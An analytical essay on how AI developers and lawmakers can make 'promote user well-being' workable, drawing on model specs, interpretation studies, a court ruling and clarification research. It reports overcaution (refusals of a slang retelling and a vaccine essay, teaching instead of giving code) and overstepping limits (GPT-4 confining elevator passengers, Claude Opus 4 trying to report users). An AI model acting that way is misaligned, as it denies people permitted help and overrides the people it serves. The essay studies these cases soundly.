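Anthropic calls its model specification a constitution. The January 2026 version says Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as to what she wants now, without being paternalistic. It describes flattery and fostering isolation as corrosive, and moralising as disrespectful. It accepts reliance on Claude if the user would endorse it on reflection, a test close to the informed-desire theory of well-being. If she wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally favour autonomy. An assistant that followed this guidance could mention sleep to the student, but it would normally quiz her if she still wanted it to.

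OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. At 2 a.m., agency is a reason to let the student decide, while care might be a reason to remind her that the exam is in seven hours.

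Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Model Spec similar in philosophy and practice to the version from a year earlier. In that earlier version, *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI aimed to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe. It also made as many instructions as possible easy to override, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". OpenAI added separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). These do not cover the student, who is 19.

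When a passage is unclear, Anthropic tells Claude to prefer the interpretation that makes the constitution the "most coherent version of itself", given its text, Anthropic's stated reasons and Claude's understanding of Anthropic's intentions. OpenAI relies more on structure. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" that ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's first, then those of the company that builds the app, then the user's. If it is unclear how the Spec applies, the model should consult the goals at the start of the document. OpenAI also provides worked examples and lists of considerations for unclear cases, and the October rewrite added guidance on using context to work out what people intend.

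The chain of command does not settle the student's case. The app's policy outranks her request if the two conflict, but whether they conflict depends on whether quizzing her until 6 would promote her well-being, which is the assistant's original question. Worked examples could help if they covered cases like hers, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have several considerations pointing to the same answer, so they don't teach a model how to make hard choices. Anthropic's guidance leans towards the student's choice, but Claude still has to judge how much weight her flourishing deserves and when a remark about sleep becomes moralising.

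Both companies leave room for judgement on purpose. Anthropic concedes that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate, but thinks judgement works better in unforeseen situations. It also worries about what a model learns from a bad rule. If Anthropic trained Claude to always recommend professional help when someone raised an emotional subject, even when that didn't help, Claude might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person.

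OpenAI writes more rules, partly because a model rarely knows a user's full situation and partly because people can't debate or correct a rule that nobody has written down. It also doesn't want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own, because if OpenAI trained them to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone. OpenAI accepts that rules can't cover everything. But it rejects the idea that a clever enough model could work out the right behaviour from "be helpful and safe", because intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another, and the same objection applies to "promote user well-being".

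### The couple in the elevator

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example of how much can depend on a model's reading. He, Nadeem and colleagues asked GPT-4 to act as a robot that operates an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. In the scenario, the city is in lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple who seem not to know this insist on going to the lobby.

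GPT-4 shut the doors and kept the elevator where it was. It acknowledged that this could count as imprisonment, and so as harm, but judged the virus worse. The researchers then told it that eight hours had passed, and later another eight, and that one passenger was crying. It still kept the doors shut, though it suggested alerting building management. He et al. write that it eventually released the couple, but the transcript they print ends before that.

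GPT-4 identified both readings of "harm" and ranked safety above liberty, although the first law does not specify that ranking. An assistant that treated "well-being" the same way might lock the student out of the app until morning and classify the lockout as compliance.

### Five judges and 56 rules

To find out how often readings diverge, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude. They asked five openly available models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, whether chatbot replies complied with each rule. The replies came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Each judge answered yes or no, and the researchers measured disagreement by the entropy of the answers,

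D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y),

where P(y) is the share of judges who gave answer y. Five identical answers score 0, a 4–1 split scores 0.72 and a 3–2 split scores 0.97.

In a sample of 1,000 conversations, the judges disagreed more than half the time on 20 of the 56 rules. They disagreed in 94% of conversations on one rule, which requires a reply to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and fair treatment. Another rule, with an average entropy of 0.39, requires replies to respect a list of rights that includes both rest and education, the two goods that compete in the student's case.

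Much of the disagreement was probably about whether a rule applied. A soup recipe does not recognise anybody's right to equality, so one judge may say that it breaks the rule and another that the rule is irrelevant. He and colleagues note that the training method they studied, in which a model critiques replies against written principles, does not explicitly check whether a principle applies. The study app's policy has the same problem, since it's unclear whether ten ordinary flashcards at four in the afternoon "promote" well-being or have nothing to do with it.

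He and colleagues then tested the five rules that divided the judges most on 5,000 conversations. The judges worked first without guidance and then under each of 12 interpretive strategies adapted from legal practice. Under the "narrow" strategy, they were to apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at a purpose. Under the "broad" strategy, they were to ask what a reasonable designer would have wanted the rule to achieve. Other strategies were more technical, such as treating any list in a rule as complete. The table shows the average entropy for each rule, with its wording shortened.

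| Rule | No strategy | Narrow | Broad | Best of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The best strategy reduced disagreement by between a quarter and a third, but no strategy was best for all five rules. For the rule about humanity's benefit, 11 of the 12 strategies increased disagreement more, on average, where the judges had previously agreed than they reduced it elsewhere, a drawback that the averages hide. A company would therefore have to test an instruction such as "read the policy broadly" on its own policy before expecting consistent results.

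When the narrow and broad strategies led to opposite verdicts, the models' unguided answers usually matched the broad one. This varied by rule. For example, the unguided answers mostly leaned narrow on a rule against offending non-western cultural traditions. A company that gives no instruction on interpretation therefore still gets a particular reading, without knowing which one.

### Rewriting the rules

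In a separate experiment, He and colleagues changed the rules instead of the judges' instructions. A single model played 12 interpreters by applying each strategy in turn, and a smaller model rewrote the five rules on which those interpreters disagreed most. In the more successful method, the researchers trained the smaller model with the reward

r = 0.8 × agreement + 0.2 × similarity to the original wording.

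In a test on 5,000 new conversations, the original rules had average entropies between 0.27 and 0.41, and the best revisions had entropies between 0.02 and 0.10.

These effects are large, but some of the improvement seems to come from making the rules less demanding. One rule originally required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty, but the revised version only says they must not "promote or condone" it. Every interpreter can now pass a soup recipe, which neither discourages nor promotes torture. Two of the other four rules also changed from a demand to a prohibition. Most of the seven people who reviewed the torture rule thought the revision kept its meaning, but a duty to oppose something is different from a duty not to support it. If the study app's company changed "promote user well-being" to "do not harm user well-being", its reviewers might agree more often,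 but the assistant would no longer have to benefit the student.

The other method used prompting without training. In one absurd result, it turned a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity into a requirement that every reply contain at least one original song or rhyme that teaches positive behaviour. It is easy to agree on whether a reply contains a song. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes judgements more consistent but doesn't guarantee that they match what the rule's author intended.

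### Three hundred thousand conflicts

WildChat consists of ordinary conversations, in which values may seldom conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) created conflicts deliberately in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real use, and had AI models write requests in which the two values competed. They also made versions in which the user already had a strong opinion. They then analyzed how twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to more than 300,000 of these queries.

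For each query, a model wrote a scale running from replies that strongly opposed a value (0) to replies that strongly favoured it (6), and then placed the twelve replies on it. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation (SD) of these scores, using whichever of the two values divided the models more:

D = max(SD for value 1, SD for value 2).

At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 queries, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. The researchers designed the queries to provoke disagreement, so these numbers don't measure how often models disagree in everyday use.

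In one query that resembles the student's, a user with a programming assignment due the next day asks for a function that sorts a list of numbers. Three older Claude models offered to teach the user how to write it instead of just providing the code. Zhang and colleagues present this as possible overcaution. In ImpactBench, the MIT Media Lab's test with simulated users, helping a student reason her way to her own solution counts as good behaviour. The two teams disagree about what is good for the user, and more data on how models behave would not show which is right.

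Models from the same developer had similar priorities on many values. Claude models, for instance, more often expressed ethical responsibility, and OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency. "Personal growth and wellbeing" did not follow this pattern. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers have paid less attention to values like this one when they shape a model's character. If so, the study app's company could not use the developer's name to predict how an assistant will treat the student.

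Zhang and colleagues also examined whether five OpenAI models had followed OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 judged the replies by majority vote. They found violations in all five models' replies for 1.1% of randomly sampled queries and 5.1% of queries on which the five had disagreed strongly. If five quite different replies all break the Spec, its principles probably conflict or are unclear, although all five models could also have answered badly.

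The judges often disagreed. Claude found a problem with 48.1% of the 5,000 replies, Gemini with 36.5% and o3 with 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of replies, compared with the 51% to 54% expected if they had flagged replies at random at those rates. Corrected for chance, their agreement was moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.42).

One of their disputes was about paternalism. A user wanted to share her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust with friends and asked for a version in Gen-Z slang and emojis. The OpenAI model declined, citing respect for the story. Gemini judged that the refusal complied with the Spec, which allows the assistant to push back politely on requests that run "counter to the user's best interests". Claude judged that it broke the Spec, because the account belonged to the user and the Spec allows the assistant to transform user-supplied material.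 The judges had the same Spec, but its phrase about best interests is no clearer than "promote user well-being".

An audit that tests one principle at a time could miss disputes like this. SpecEval, an automated framework that Ahmed and colleagues published in 2025, mainly tests principles individually, using queries designed to make a model break a given principle. Zhang and colleagues argue that many failures come from conflicts between principles.

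Developers have since replaced the models in both experiments, so the percentages may not describe current assistants. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its newer models comply better with the Model Spec in most areas. However, a model can comply more reliably where the Spec is clear and still differ from other models where it is ambiguous.

### What agreement between models shows

Agreement among several models is weaker evidence that a reading is correct when the models don't judge independently. Suppose each of five judges is right 70% of the time. If they judge independently and all agree, they are right 98.6% of the time. But suppose that in half of all cases they share one judgment, which is also right 70% of the time, and in the other half they judge independently. A unanimous verdict is then right about 74% of the time, only slightly more often than a single judge.

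Real models probably aren't independent, since they learn from much of the same text. All five of He and colleagues' judges tended towards broad readings, so a unanimous verdict may partly reflect that shared tendency.

Zhang and colleagues report that all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers think this violated the Model Spec, which required models to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. The Spec included an example in which the assistant should write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. A defender of the refusals could reply that the Spec also required accuracy, and the models' agreement doesn't help decide who is right.

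These arguments assume that a correct reading exists, but reasonable people disagree about what "well-being" means. Models that agree about it may only have learned the same side of that dispute. If every assistant told the student to go to bed, the reason might be that the internet contains much more advice to sleep than to stay up.

In a better test, the policy's writers would decide a set of cases before seeing any model's answers. If the models then gave the same answers, the company would know that they read the policy as it does, though the company could still be wrong about what is good for students. Disagreement between models is easier to interpret than agreement. Zhang and colleagues checked their judges' disputes and found that most came from different interpretations of the Spec, not from oversights. If capable models disagree in that way, the wording probably allows more than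 one reading.

### Judgement or tighter rules

Companies still have reason to keep broad principles. A ban on sessions after midnight would fail shift workers and a student who had slept from five in the afternoon until one in the morning. An assistant that understood why sleep matters would see that she could study without losing sleep. Broad standards also adapt better to an uncertain future and help people with different views agree on a text, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

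He et al. object that broad standards work in law because judges follow precedent and higher courts can review their interpretations, while AI models have no comparable checks. An assistant answers each student in private, so two students could make the same request on the same night and get different answers without anyone noticing.

He et al. also worry about what a vague principle might permit. An early constitution for Claude included a preference for responses that were "less risky for humanity in the long run", which a model could take as a reason to act against its user. Anthropic later found that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities when it thought they were doing something egregiously immoral, though the company had not explicitly told it to. He et al. concede that it is hard to show any principle caused this.

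Legal philosophers have had a similar argument about judges. Hart thought that when the rules don't settle a case, judges have discretion and make new law. Ronald Dworkin replied that principles still bind them, and that they must look for the interpretation that shows the law as a whole in its best light. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* draws on Dworkin to compare AI models with judges, and Anthropic's instruction to look for the most coherent version of its constitution is close to Dworkin's view. The usual objection to Dworkin is that judges with different values will find different interpretations best. This is a serious objection for well-being, because a model that ranks health first and a model that ranks self-direction first could each give a coherent account of the same policy.

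Anthropic's argument for judgement is most convincing when people agree about the aim and only the facts vary, as with the student who slept in the afternoon, and weaker when they disagree about the aim. The company could therefore let the assistant judge how tired a student is, but decide for itself whether an adult's informed choice normally outweighs her sleep. Otherwise the assistant will make that decision, and may make it differently when the company switches to a new model.

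## Replacing the broad term with narrower rules

Once a company has decided how to weigh an adult's choice against her sleep, it has to write rules that engineers, reviewers and software will all apply in the same way. Lawmakers who want to protect well-being have the same problem. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, decided on 12 March 2026, three federal appeals judges on the Ninth Circuit held that parts of a California law were probably too vague to enforce, because businesses could not tell what would count as harming a child's "well-being".

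### NetChoice v. Bonta

California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022 to protect the "privacy, safety, and well-being" of under-18s who use online services. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before the Act took effect. One provision it challenged bars businesses from using a child's personal information in ways they know, or have reason to know, are "materially detrimental" to the child's physical health, mental health or well-being. Another applies a similar test to "dark patterns", which are interfaces that undermine people's ability to choose. Other provisions allow some uses of children's data if a business can show a compelling reason why they are in "the best interests of children".

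American courts treat a law as void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits, or if it encourages arbitrary enforcement. They apply the doctrine more strictly when a law affects speech. Courts use "vague" more broadly than philosophers do, since a law can also be void because its key term is contested or too general.

California argued that the words had a plain meaning, roughly a meaningful harm to a child's body, mind, or overall health and happiness. Its examples included using a child's data to connect her with an abuser, or to recommend tobacco or gambling to her. The judges thought these examples were too extreme to help, because the Act gave no guidance on harder cases such as sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings. Suppose the study app used a 17-year-old's record of wrong answers to send her a reminder at 11 p.m., and she stayed up an extra hour to revise.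 Nobody could tell from the Act whether losing that hour of sleep was a "material" harm.

The judges also worried that a business could be liable because of one child's reaction. If each of n children has a small chance p of reacting badly to a feature, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of a million children has a one in 100,000 chance of being affected, the chance that at least one is affected is more than 99.99%. The expected number is ten, and the penalty for a negligent violation is at most $2,500 per affected child, so the business would expect to pay no more than $25,000. A large company could afford that, but it still wouldn't know which features it had to change.

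California replied that a business is liable only if it knew of the harm or had reason to know. Such a requirement can make up for a law's unclear wording when it concerns an ordinary fact, such as whether a buyer will use a medicine to make illegal drugs. It helps less here, because a company can know that a student lost an hour's sleep without knowing whether the loss is material under the law.

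California pointed to family law for "best interests", a phrase judges have long used there to decide child custody. The Ninth Circuit agreed that the phrase is clear enough in that setting. But a family judge decides from evidence about a particular child, and California's courts have said that fixed rules would be inappropriate in such cases. A business has to decide in advance, without such evidence, what is best for every child who might use its service.

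Nearly every legal term has borderline cases, so sleep loss and hurt feelings alone would not be enough to condemn the Act. The comparison with family courts is more convincing because it explains how the same words can work in one institution and fail in another. The study app's assistant in some ways resembles the family judge, since it can ask the student about her night, while the engineers who configure it are more like the businesses.

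The ruling is preliminary. It kept in place an order that stops California from enforcing these provisions while the lawsuit continues. NetChoice had to show only that it was likely to win to keep that order. The judges lifted the rest of the order under appeal, including the part on estimating users' ages, and sent the case back to the lower court.

The doctrine applies to laws, so no court would use it to strike down a company's own policy. The reasons behind it still apply, because engineers need to know what a policy requires, and two reviewers shouldn't reach opposite verdicts on the same session. The word "well-being" caused trouble in the provisions that businesses had to obey, and the ruling leaves it in the Act's statement of purpose.

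### When it pays to decide in advance

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50, from standards, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares them by cost. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out their content in advance. Standards cost more to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to work out what they require, and a judge has to do it again afterwards. Kaplow adds that people's conduct is more likely to match a rule, since they can find out more cheaply what it requires.

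A small model shows when a rule is worth writing. Suppose a rule costs F more to write than a standard and saves s each time someone applies it, but also makes some mistakes that a standard would avoid, at an average cost of e per case. Over n cases, the rule pays if

n(s − e) > F.

Suppose the study app's company needs 60 hours to write a good rule about late sessions, and the rule saves a reviewer nine minutes per session. If the rule makes no extra mistakes, the company recovers those 60 hours after 400 sessions. If it gets one extra session in twenty wrong, and each mistake does as much damage as two wasted hours, recovering the time takes 1,200 sessions. If each mistake does as much damage as three wasted hours, the company never recovers the time, however many students use the app.

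An AI reviewer can read a session in seconds whether it applies a rule or a standard, so saving reviewers' time becomes a weaker reason to choose a rule. The case for a rule then depends more on making verdicts consistent and letting engineers and students know in advance what the assistant will do.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how detailed a command is from when someone decides its content. "No sessions after midnight" is a rule, and so is a two-page version with exceptions for shift workers, naps and time zones. Complaints that rules are crude are often about simple rules. A company can add detail, but the detailed version takes longer to write and fewer people will read it.

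Requests for late sessions before exams are common and fairly similar, so the company should probably decide in advance how to handle them. Writing a rule for the student who wants to be quizzed throughout an overnight flight would be a waste of effort.

### From a value to a rule

Some requirements engineers, who work out what a system has to do before others build it, now write social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules in a restricted language that lawyers and doctors can read and software can check. A company might learn from IEEE 7010's dashboard that its users are sleeping less, while a SLEEC rule specifies what the assistant should do about it.

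A SLEEC rule has the form "when this happens, then do that". The trigger is an event, such as a request. It can also depend on measures, which are facts the system can look up, such as the time. "Within" sets a deadline for the response, and "unless" introduces an exception.

*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to derive such rules from values. Its case study is a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs and adapts when her condition or consent changes. The paper uses consent as a proxy for autonomy, one of the values at stake, and so sets the goal of monitoring only the vital signs that the patient has authorised. It records the laws and ethical principles behind this goal and breaks the goal into tasks, such as explaining the purpose of the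 monitoring and obtaining consent. Software then turns the goals and tasks into rules, and anyone who objects to a rule can trace it back to the value it came from.

A tool called LEGOS-SLEEC then looks for two kinds of conflict. In a vacuous conflict, a rule can never be triggered without breaking another rule. For example, a study app might have one rule for when a child under 13 finishes a session and another that stops children under 13 from starting one. In a situational conflict, two rules work well most of the time but require incompatible responses in some possible situation. Silva Junior and colleagues describe a patient who asks to stop the monitoring while her health risk is high. One rule requires the system to notify a caregiver, but another blocks the notification because she has asked for privacy and hasn't agreed to the caregiver being notified.

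In the case study, the tool found a situational conflict between two rules. If a patient reduced her consent while the system was tracking her outdoors, one rule required it to stop and the other required it to continue. The researchers presented the conflict to two requirements experts and the engineer responsible for the system. The engineer said that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The three agreed that when a patient allows only partial tracking, the system should anonymize her data and change how it transmits them. They then removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking.

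The tool succeeded in finding a conflict that people could easily have missed and showing which goals caused it. The resolution is more doubtful because, although anonymity protects a patient's identity, the system could now continue some tracking for which she had withdrawn her consent. No patient took part in the negotiation, although the researchers recommend involving non-technical people. They call the evaluation preliminary, and it covers only one system and one session.

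A value can also slip away when someone translates it into symbols. Silva Junior and colleagues give a formal version of the consent goal:

∀s ∈ Sensors: (ConsentStatus = Full ∧ s ∉ AuthorizedSensors) ⇒ ¬Monitor(s).

Taken literally, this formula forbids unauthorised monitoring only when the patient has given full consent. If she has given partial consent, it places no limit on the system, although she needs one most in that case. A separate task in the model deals with partial consent, so the gap may do no harm there. But a drafter who checked only the formula could believe the goal was safe.

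### Three rules for the study app

The study app's company might begin its rules by defining "AccuracyFell" as a drop of 20 percentage points in the student's share of correct answers within an hour.

| Rule | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| When SessionRequested and hour < 5 and hoursToExam < 12, then OfferOneHour within 1 minute | A student went to bed at 8 p.m. and got up at 4 a.m. to revise |
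| When AccuracyFell, then SuggestStopping within 5 minutes | A student has moved on to a topic she skipped, and gets answers wrong because she needs the practice |
| When StopDeclined, then not SuggestStopping for the rest of the session, unless userUnwell | A student who declined at 3 a.m. mentions at 5 that she is about to drive to her exam |

The rule about late requests gives a reasonable result for the 19-year-old who asks at 2 a.m. to study until 6. The assistant offers her an hour of studying, and she can still insist on all four.

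A conflict checker would find that two of the rules can conflict later in the night. Suppose she turns down a suggestion to stop at 3 a.m. and her accuracy has dropped again by 4 a.m. The rule about accuracy now requires the assistant to suggest stopping, and the rule about declined suggestions forbids it. The company could fix this by adding "unless stopDeclined" to the rule about accuracy, or by allowing one more suggestion after an hour. Either change requires the company to decide how much her self-direction should count against her rest, which the checker can't do.

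The checker would not find any of the cases in the table, because in each case the rules are consistent with one another but lead to bad advice. To find such cases, someone has to imagine particular students and ask whether the rule would help them.

Exceptions can fix some of these failures. "Unless hoursSlept > 5" would exempt the early riser. But the app would then have to find out how long she had slept, and it would treat a new parent who slept six hours in short stretches as well rested. Each exception requires another fact about the student and has borderline cases of its own.

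### Richardson's test for a narrower norm

The philosopher Henry Richardson offers a way to check whether a narrower norm is still a version of the broad one. According to Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, Richardson set three conditions:

1. Anything that fully complies with the narrower norm also complies with the original.
2. The narrower norm adds substance, such as who must do what, when, where, how or to whom. It does not merely carve out an exception.
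3. The additions are relevant to the original norm.

The first condition is that every response that fully complies with the narrower norm also fully complies with the broad one. Furlan's example starts from "respect autonomy", which a hospital could specify as a duty to respect the autonomy of competent patients by following their advance directives once they become incompetent. A doctor who follows the directives still respects the patient's autonomy, and now knows what to do when the patient is unconscious.

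The test identifies rules that look like clarifications but require less than the original, such as "do not harm user well-being" or the revised rule on torture in He and colleagues' experiment. The new policy for the body sensors also seems to fail, because it would allow anonymous tracking that the patient hasn't authorised.

It is harder to tell whether a rule passes the test. Suppose the company writes, "When an adult asks to study late, tell her once what losing sleep may do to her recall, then follow her decision." People who rank self-direction first will say that an assistant that obeys this rule promotes the student's well-being, but people who rank health first will say that on some nights it doesn't. The test lets them see their disagreement in a single sentence, but they can't apply its first condition without deciding what well-being is.

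Richardson recommended specification as an alternative to balancing, which means weighing principles against each other case by case. He thought balancing was arbitrary and hard to justify to others. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, he writes that people who face a conflict can "prune and adjust" their principles until they support one another. For instance, if a patient refuses a beneficial treatment, a hospital might qualify its principles with clauses about her competence and the size and certainty of the benefit.

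The bioethicist Robert Veatch objects that drafters must already have ranked the principles to know which one to trim. Furlan adds that a specification can't both satisfy the original norm and change its content. That seems too strong, since the rule about advance directives does both, but Furlan's objection has force when two norms conflict. If no response fully complies with both "protect her sleep" and "do as she asks", then no response can comply with narrower versions of both, because it would also comply with the originals. Specification can end such a conflict only if the drafters accept that one of the original norms gives way in some cases, which is why Richardson does not treat them as absolute. Veatch is therefore right that somebody has to set priorities, but specification lets them do so openly and in advance, in words that others can criticise.

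Some philosophers think no set of rules could be complete. John McDowell argued that however subtly someone drafts a moral code, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. Kind acts, for example, may have nothing in common that a person could pick out without already understanding kindness. If well-being is like this, no list of SLEEC rules will match it exactly. This is a good reason to keep the list open to revision but a weaker reason not to write one, because a company only needs its rules to work better than leaving every case to an assistant's judgement.

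### Decided cases

A company can also give guidance by deciding particular cases and recording the reasons. Bioethicists call this casuistry, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* compares it to the common law, in which principles emerge from judges' decisions. Someone with a new problem asks which clear case it most resembles, and whether the two are similar enough to justify the same answer. The more the cases differ, the less confident they should be in that answer.

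The company might decide three cases about students who ask for a long session before a morning exam:

- One slept from five in the afternoon until one in the morning. The assistant quizzes her and doesn't mention sleep.
- Another has skipped a topic that is certain to come up. The assistant suggests an hour on that topic and then bed, but continues if she wants to.
- A third has been awake for two nights and describes chest pains. The assistant stops the quiz and urges her to get medical help.

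If the student at 2 a.m. feels well and has slept normally this week, her case is most like that of the student who skipped a topic. The assistant would suggest a shorter session and respect her answer.

People can agree on such cases without agreeing on a theory of well-being. A hedonist and an objective list theorist might both approve of all three decisions for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls these "incompletely theorized agreements". They suit a contested concept well because the company can act while the theoretical argument continues.

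But a list of outcomes isn't enough, because every new student resembles each of the three in some respects, and only a principle can show which respects matter. If the company recorded only that it had approved a long session for one student, the assistant might treat her subject or her age as the reason. *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?* (Stevens, 2020) discusses a California case, *Dillon v. Legg*, in which a child's mother and sister saw her die in a car accident and sued for emotional distress. The court set a precedent without saying definitely how later courts should apply it. A company can avoid this problem by recording the facts that decided each case and the changes that would have reversed the decision. For the student who slept in the afternoon, it would record that her sleep was the deciding fact and that the answer would have been different if she had slept for two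 hours.

Decided cases are easy to start with, because a small group could settle a dozen in an afternoon. They take more work to apply than a rule, since the assistant has to compare each new situation with them. When many decisions follow the same pattern, the company can turn it into a rule and keep the cases as examples.

### When the purpose drops out

A company can obey a narrow rule and still defeat its purpose. Suppose a rule bars the study app from starting a session after midnight. The company could comply by prompting students at 11:30 and letting those sessions run until dawn. The rule would then cause some of the sleepless nights it was meant to prevent, and the compliance report would show no violations.

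A rule can do similar damage even when everyone applies it in good faith. In the "Baby Doe" controversy of the mid-1980s, the US Justice Department tried to apply an anti-discrimination principle to the treatment of severely ill newborns. The principle had developed to protect women and racial minorities in education, jobs and housing. Many doctors and bioethicists thought it far too blunt for decisions about whether to end a dying infant's treatment.

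The usual remedy is to keep the broad purpose in the policy alongside the rules. The assistant could then use "promote user well-being" to interpret an unclear rule, for instance to decide whether a session counts as new if a student paused it at 11:50 and resumed at 12:10. But if the assistant may set aside any rule whenever it thinks well-being requires it, the company is again relying on the assistant's judgment of what well-being means. A reasonable compromise is to let the purpose override a rule only to prevent serious harm, and otherwise to follow the rule and change it later if it works badly. If the student is about to drive to her exam after a night without sleep, the assistant should tell her to find another way to get there, even though this breaks the rule against repeating itself.

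## When a system should ask for clarification

A company's rules will not cover every request, however carefully it drafts them. When a request isn't covered, a system can ask someone which interpretation to apply, but every question takes time, and some answers would not change what the system does. Decision theorists judge whether a question is worth asking by its value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning the answer first.

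### What an answer is worth

Suppose the study app's policy has two plausible readings. On reading A, the assistant should respect the student's choice and quiz her until 6. On reading B, it should protect her sleep. The assistant gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. Acting on the correct reading is worth 10 points, and acting on the wrong one is worth 0.

Without asking, the assistant does best to act on A, which yields 0.7 × 10 = 7 points on average. If it asks and learns which reading is correct, it gets 10 points either way. The answer is therefore worth 3 points, and the assistant should ask if asking costs less than that. In general, for an answer y and an action a with value U(a),

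VoI = E_y[max_a E(U(a) | y)] − max_a E(U(a)).

The first term is the average result when the system hears the answer and then chooses the best action. The second is the result when it chooses the best action without hearing the answer.

The answer to a clarifying question is worth less when mistakes are easy to fix. If someone can correct a wrong guess later and lose only 2 points, acting on A yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4 points, so the assistant should ask only if asking lowers the score by less than 0.6. It also matters how soon someone notices the mistake. If the assistant wrongly tells the student to go to bed, she can object within seconds, but if it wrongly helps her stay up, she can't recover the lost sleep at 6 a.m.

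A safe compromise also makes asking less valuable. If one more hour of quizzing is worth 8 points on both readings, the assistant can offer that hour without asking, and an answer would add only 2 points. Unreliable answers are also worth less. With only the two original actions to choose from, an answer that is right 90% of the time raises the expected result from 7 to 9, but one that is right 70% of the time leaves it at 7, so asking gains nothing. These figures treat the two mistakes as equally bad, which may not be true in practice.

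### Estimating the value of a question

It is easy to calculate whether a question is worth asking once someone has listed the possible readings of a request and their probabilities, but in a real conversation nobody has. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a method that uses a language model to estimate both. It treats the conversation as an assistance game, in which the user and the assistant want the same outcome but only the user knows what it is. Both receive the same reward, which is how well the result fits the user's intention minus penalties for things such as the time the user spends reading questions and writing answers.

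At each turn, REVOIR uses a language model to propose several hypotheses about what the user wants and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. The model drafts questions and simulates how a user with each intention would answer, what the assistant would do next, and how good the result would be. REVOIR asks the best question only if the expected result, after allowing for the drawbacks of asking, is better than that of acting immediately. The user's ability to correct mistakes counts in favour of acting.

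Under many earlier methods, the system instead asks whichever question most reduces its uncertainty, and continues until it is confident. This can waste questions on details that don't affect what the system does. If the student is equally likely to prefer any of four colour themes for her flashcards, asking which one she likes removes 2 bits of uncertainty. Asking whether reading A or B is correct removes only 0.88 bits, but the answer could change what the assistant does about her request. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that free information never makes the expected result worse for an assistant that chooses the best of a fixed set of actions. The information improves the expected result only if some answer would change the assistant's choice.

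REVOIR was tested on two tasks. In one, an assistant answers ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which depends on the version of the film. In the other, called ADAPT, it prepares meals in a simulated kitchen for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of these preferences, compared with 44% for a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions.

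REVOIR also scored about 6 percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked. Always asking should provide at least as much information, so some of REVOIR's advantage probably comes from using the answers better. REVOIR also had examples of other users' preferences. Without them, it satisfied 50–52%, about the same as always asking, while asking one eleventh as many questions. This result is better evidence than the 6-point lead that REVOIR chose its questions well.

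REVOIR also adapted when users could correct its answers. In one configuration of the question-answering task, it asked 2.6 questions per conversation instead of 5.6, users made 1.3 corrections, and its answers were about as good. A model with a standard prompt asked more questions when users could correct it, 4.5 instead of 3.8.

Without REVOIR's calculation of a question's value, GPT-5.4-mini asked fewer questions when the researchers raised its reasoning effort, and very few above the "low" setting. They infer that the model used the extra effort to improve its answer instead of considering whether to ask. A company therefore can't assume that an assistant will ask more often just because it thinks for longer.

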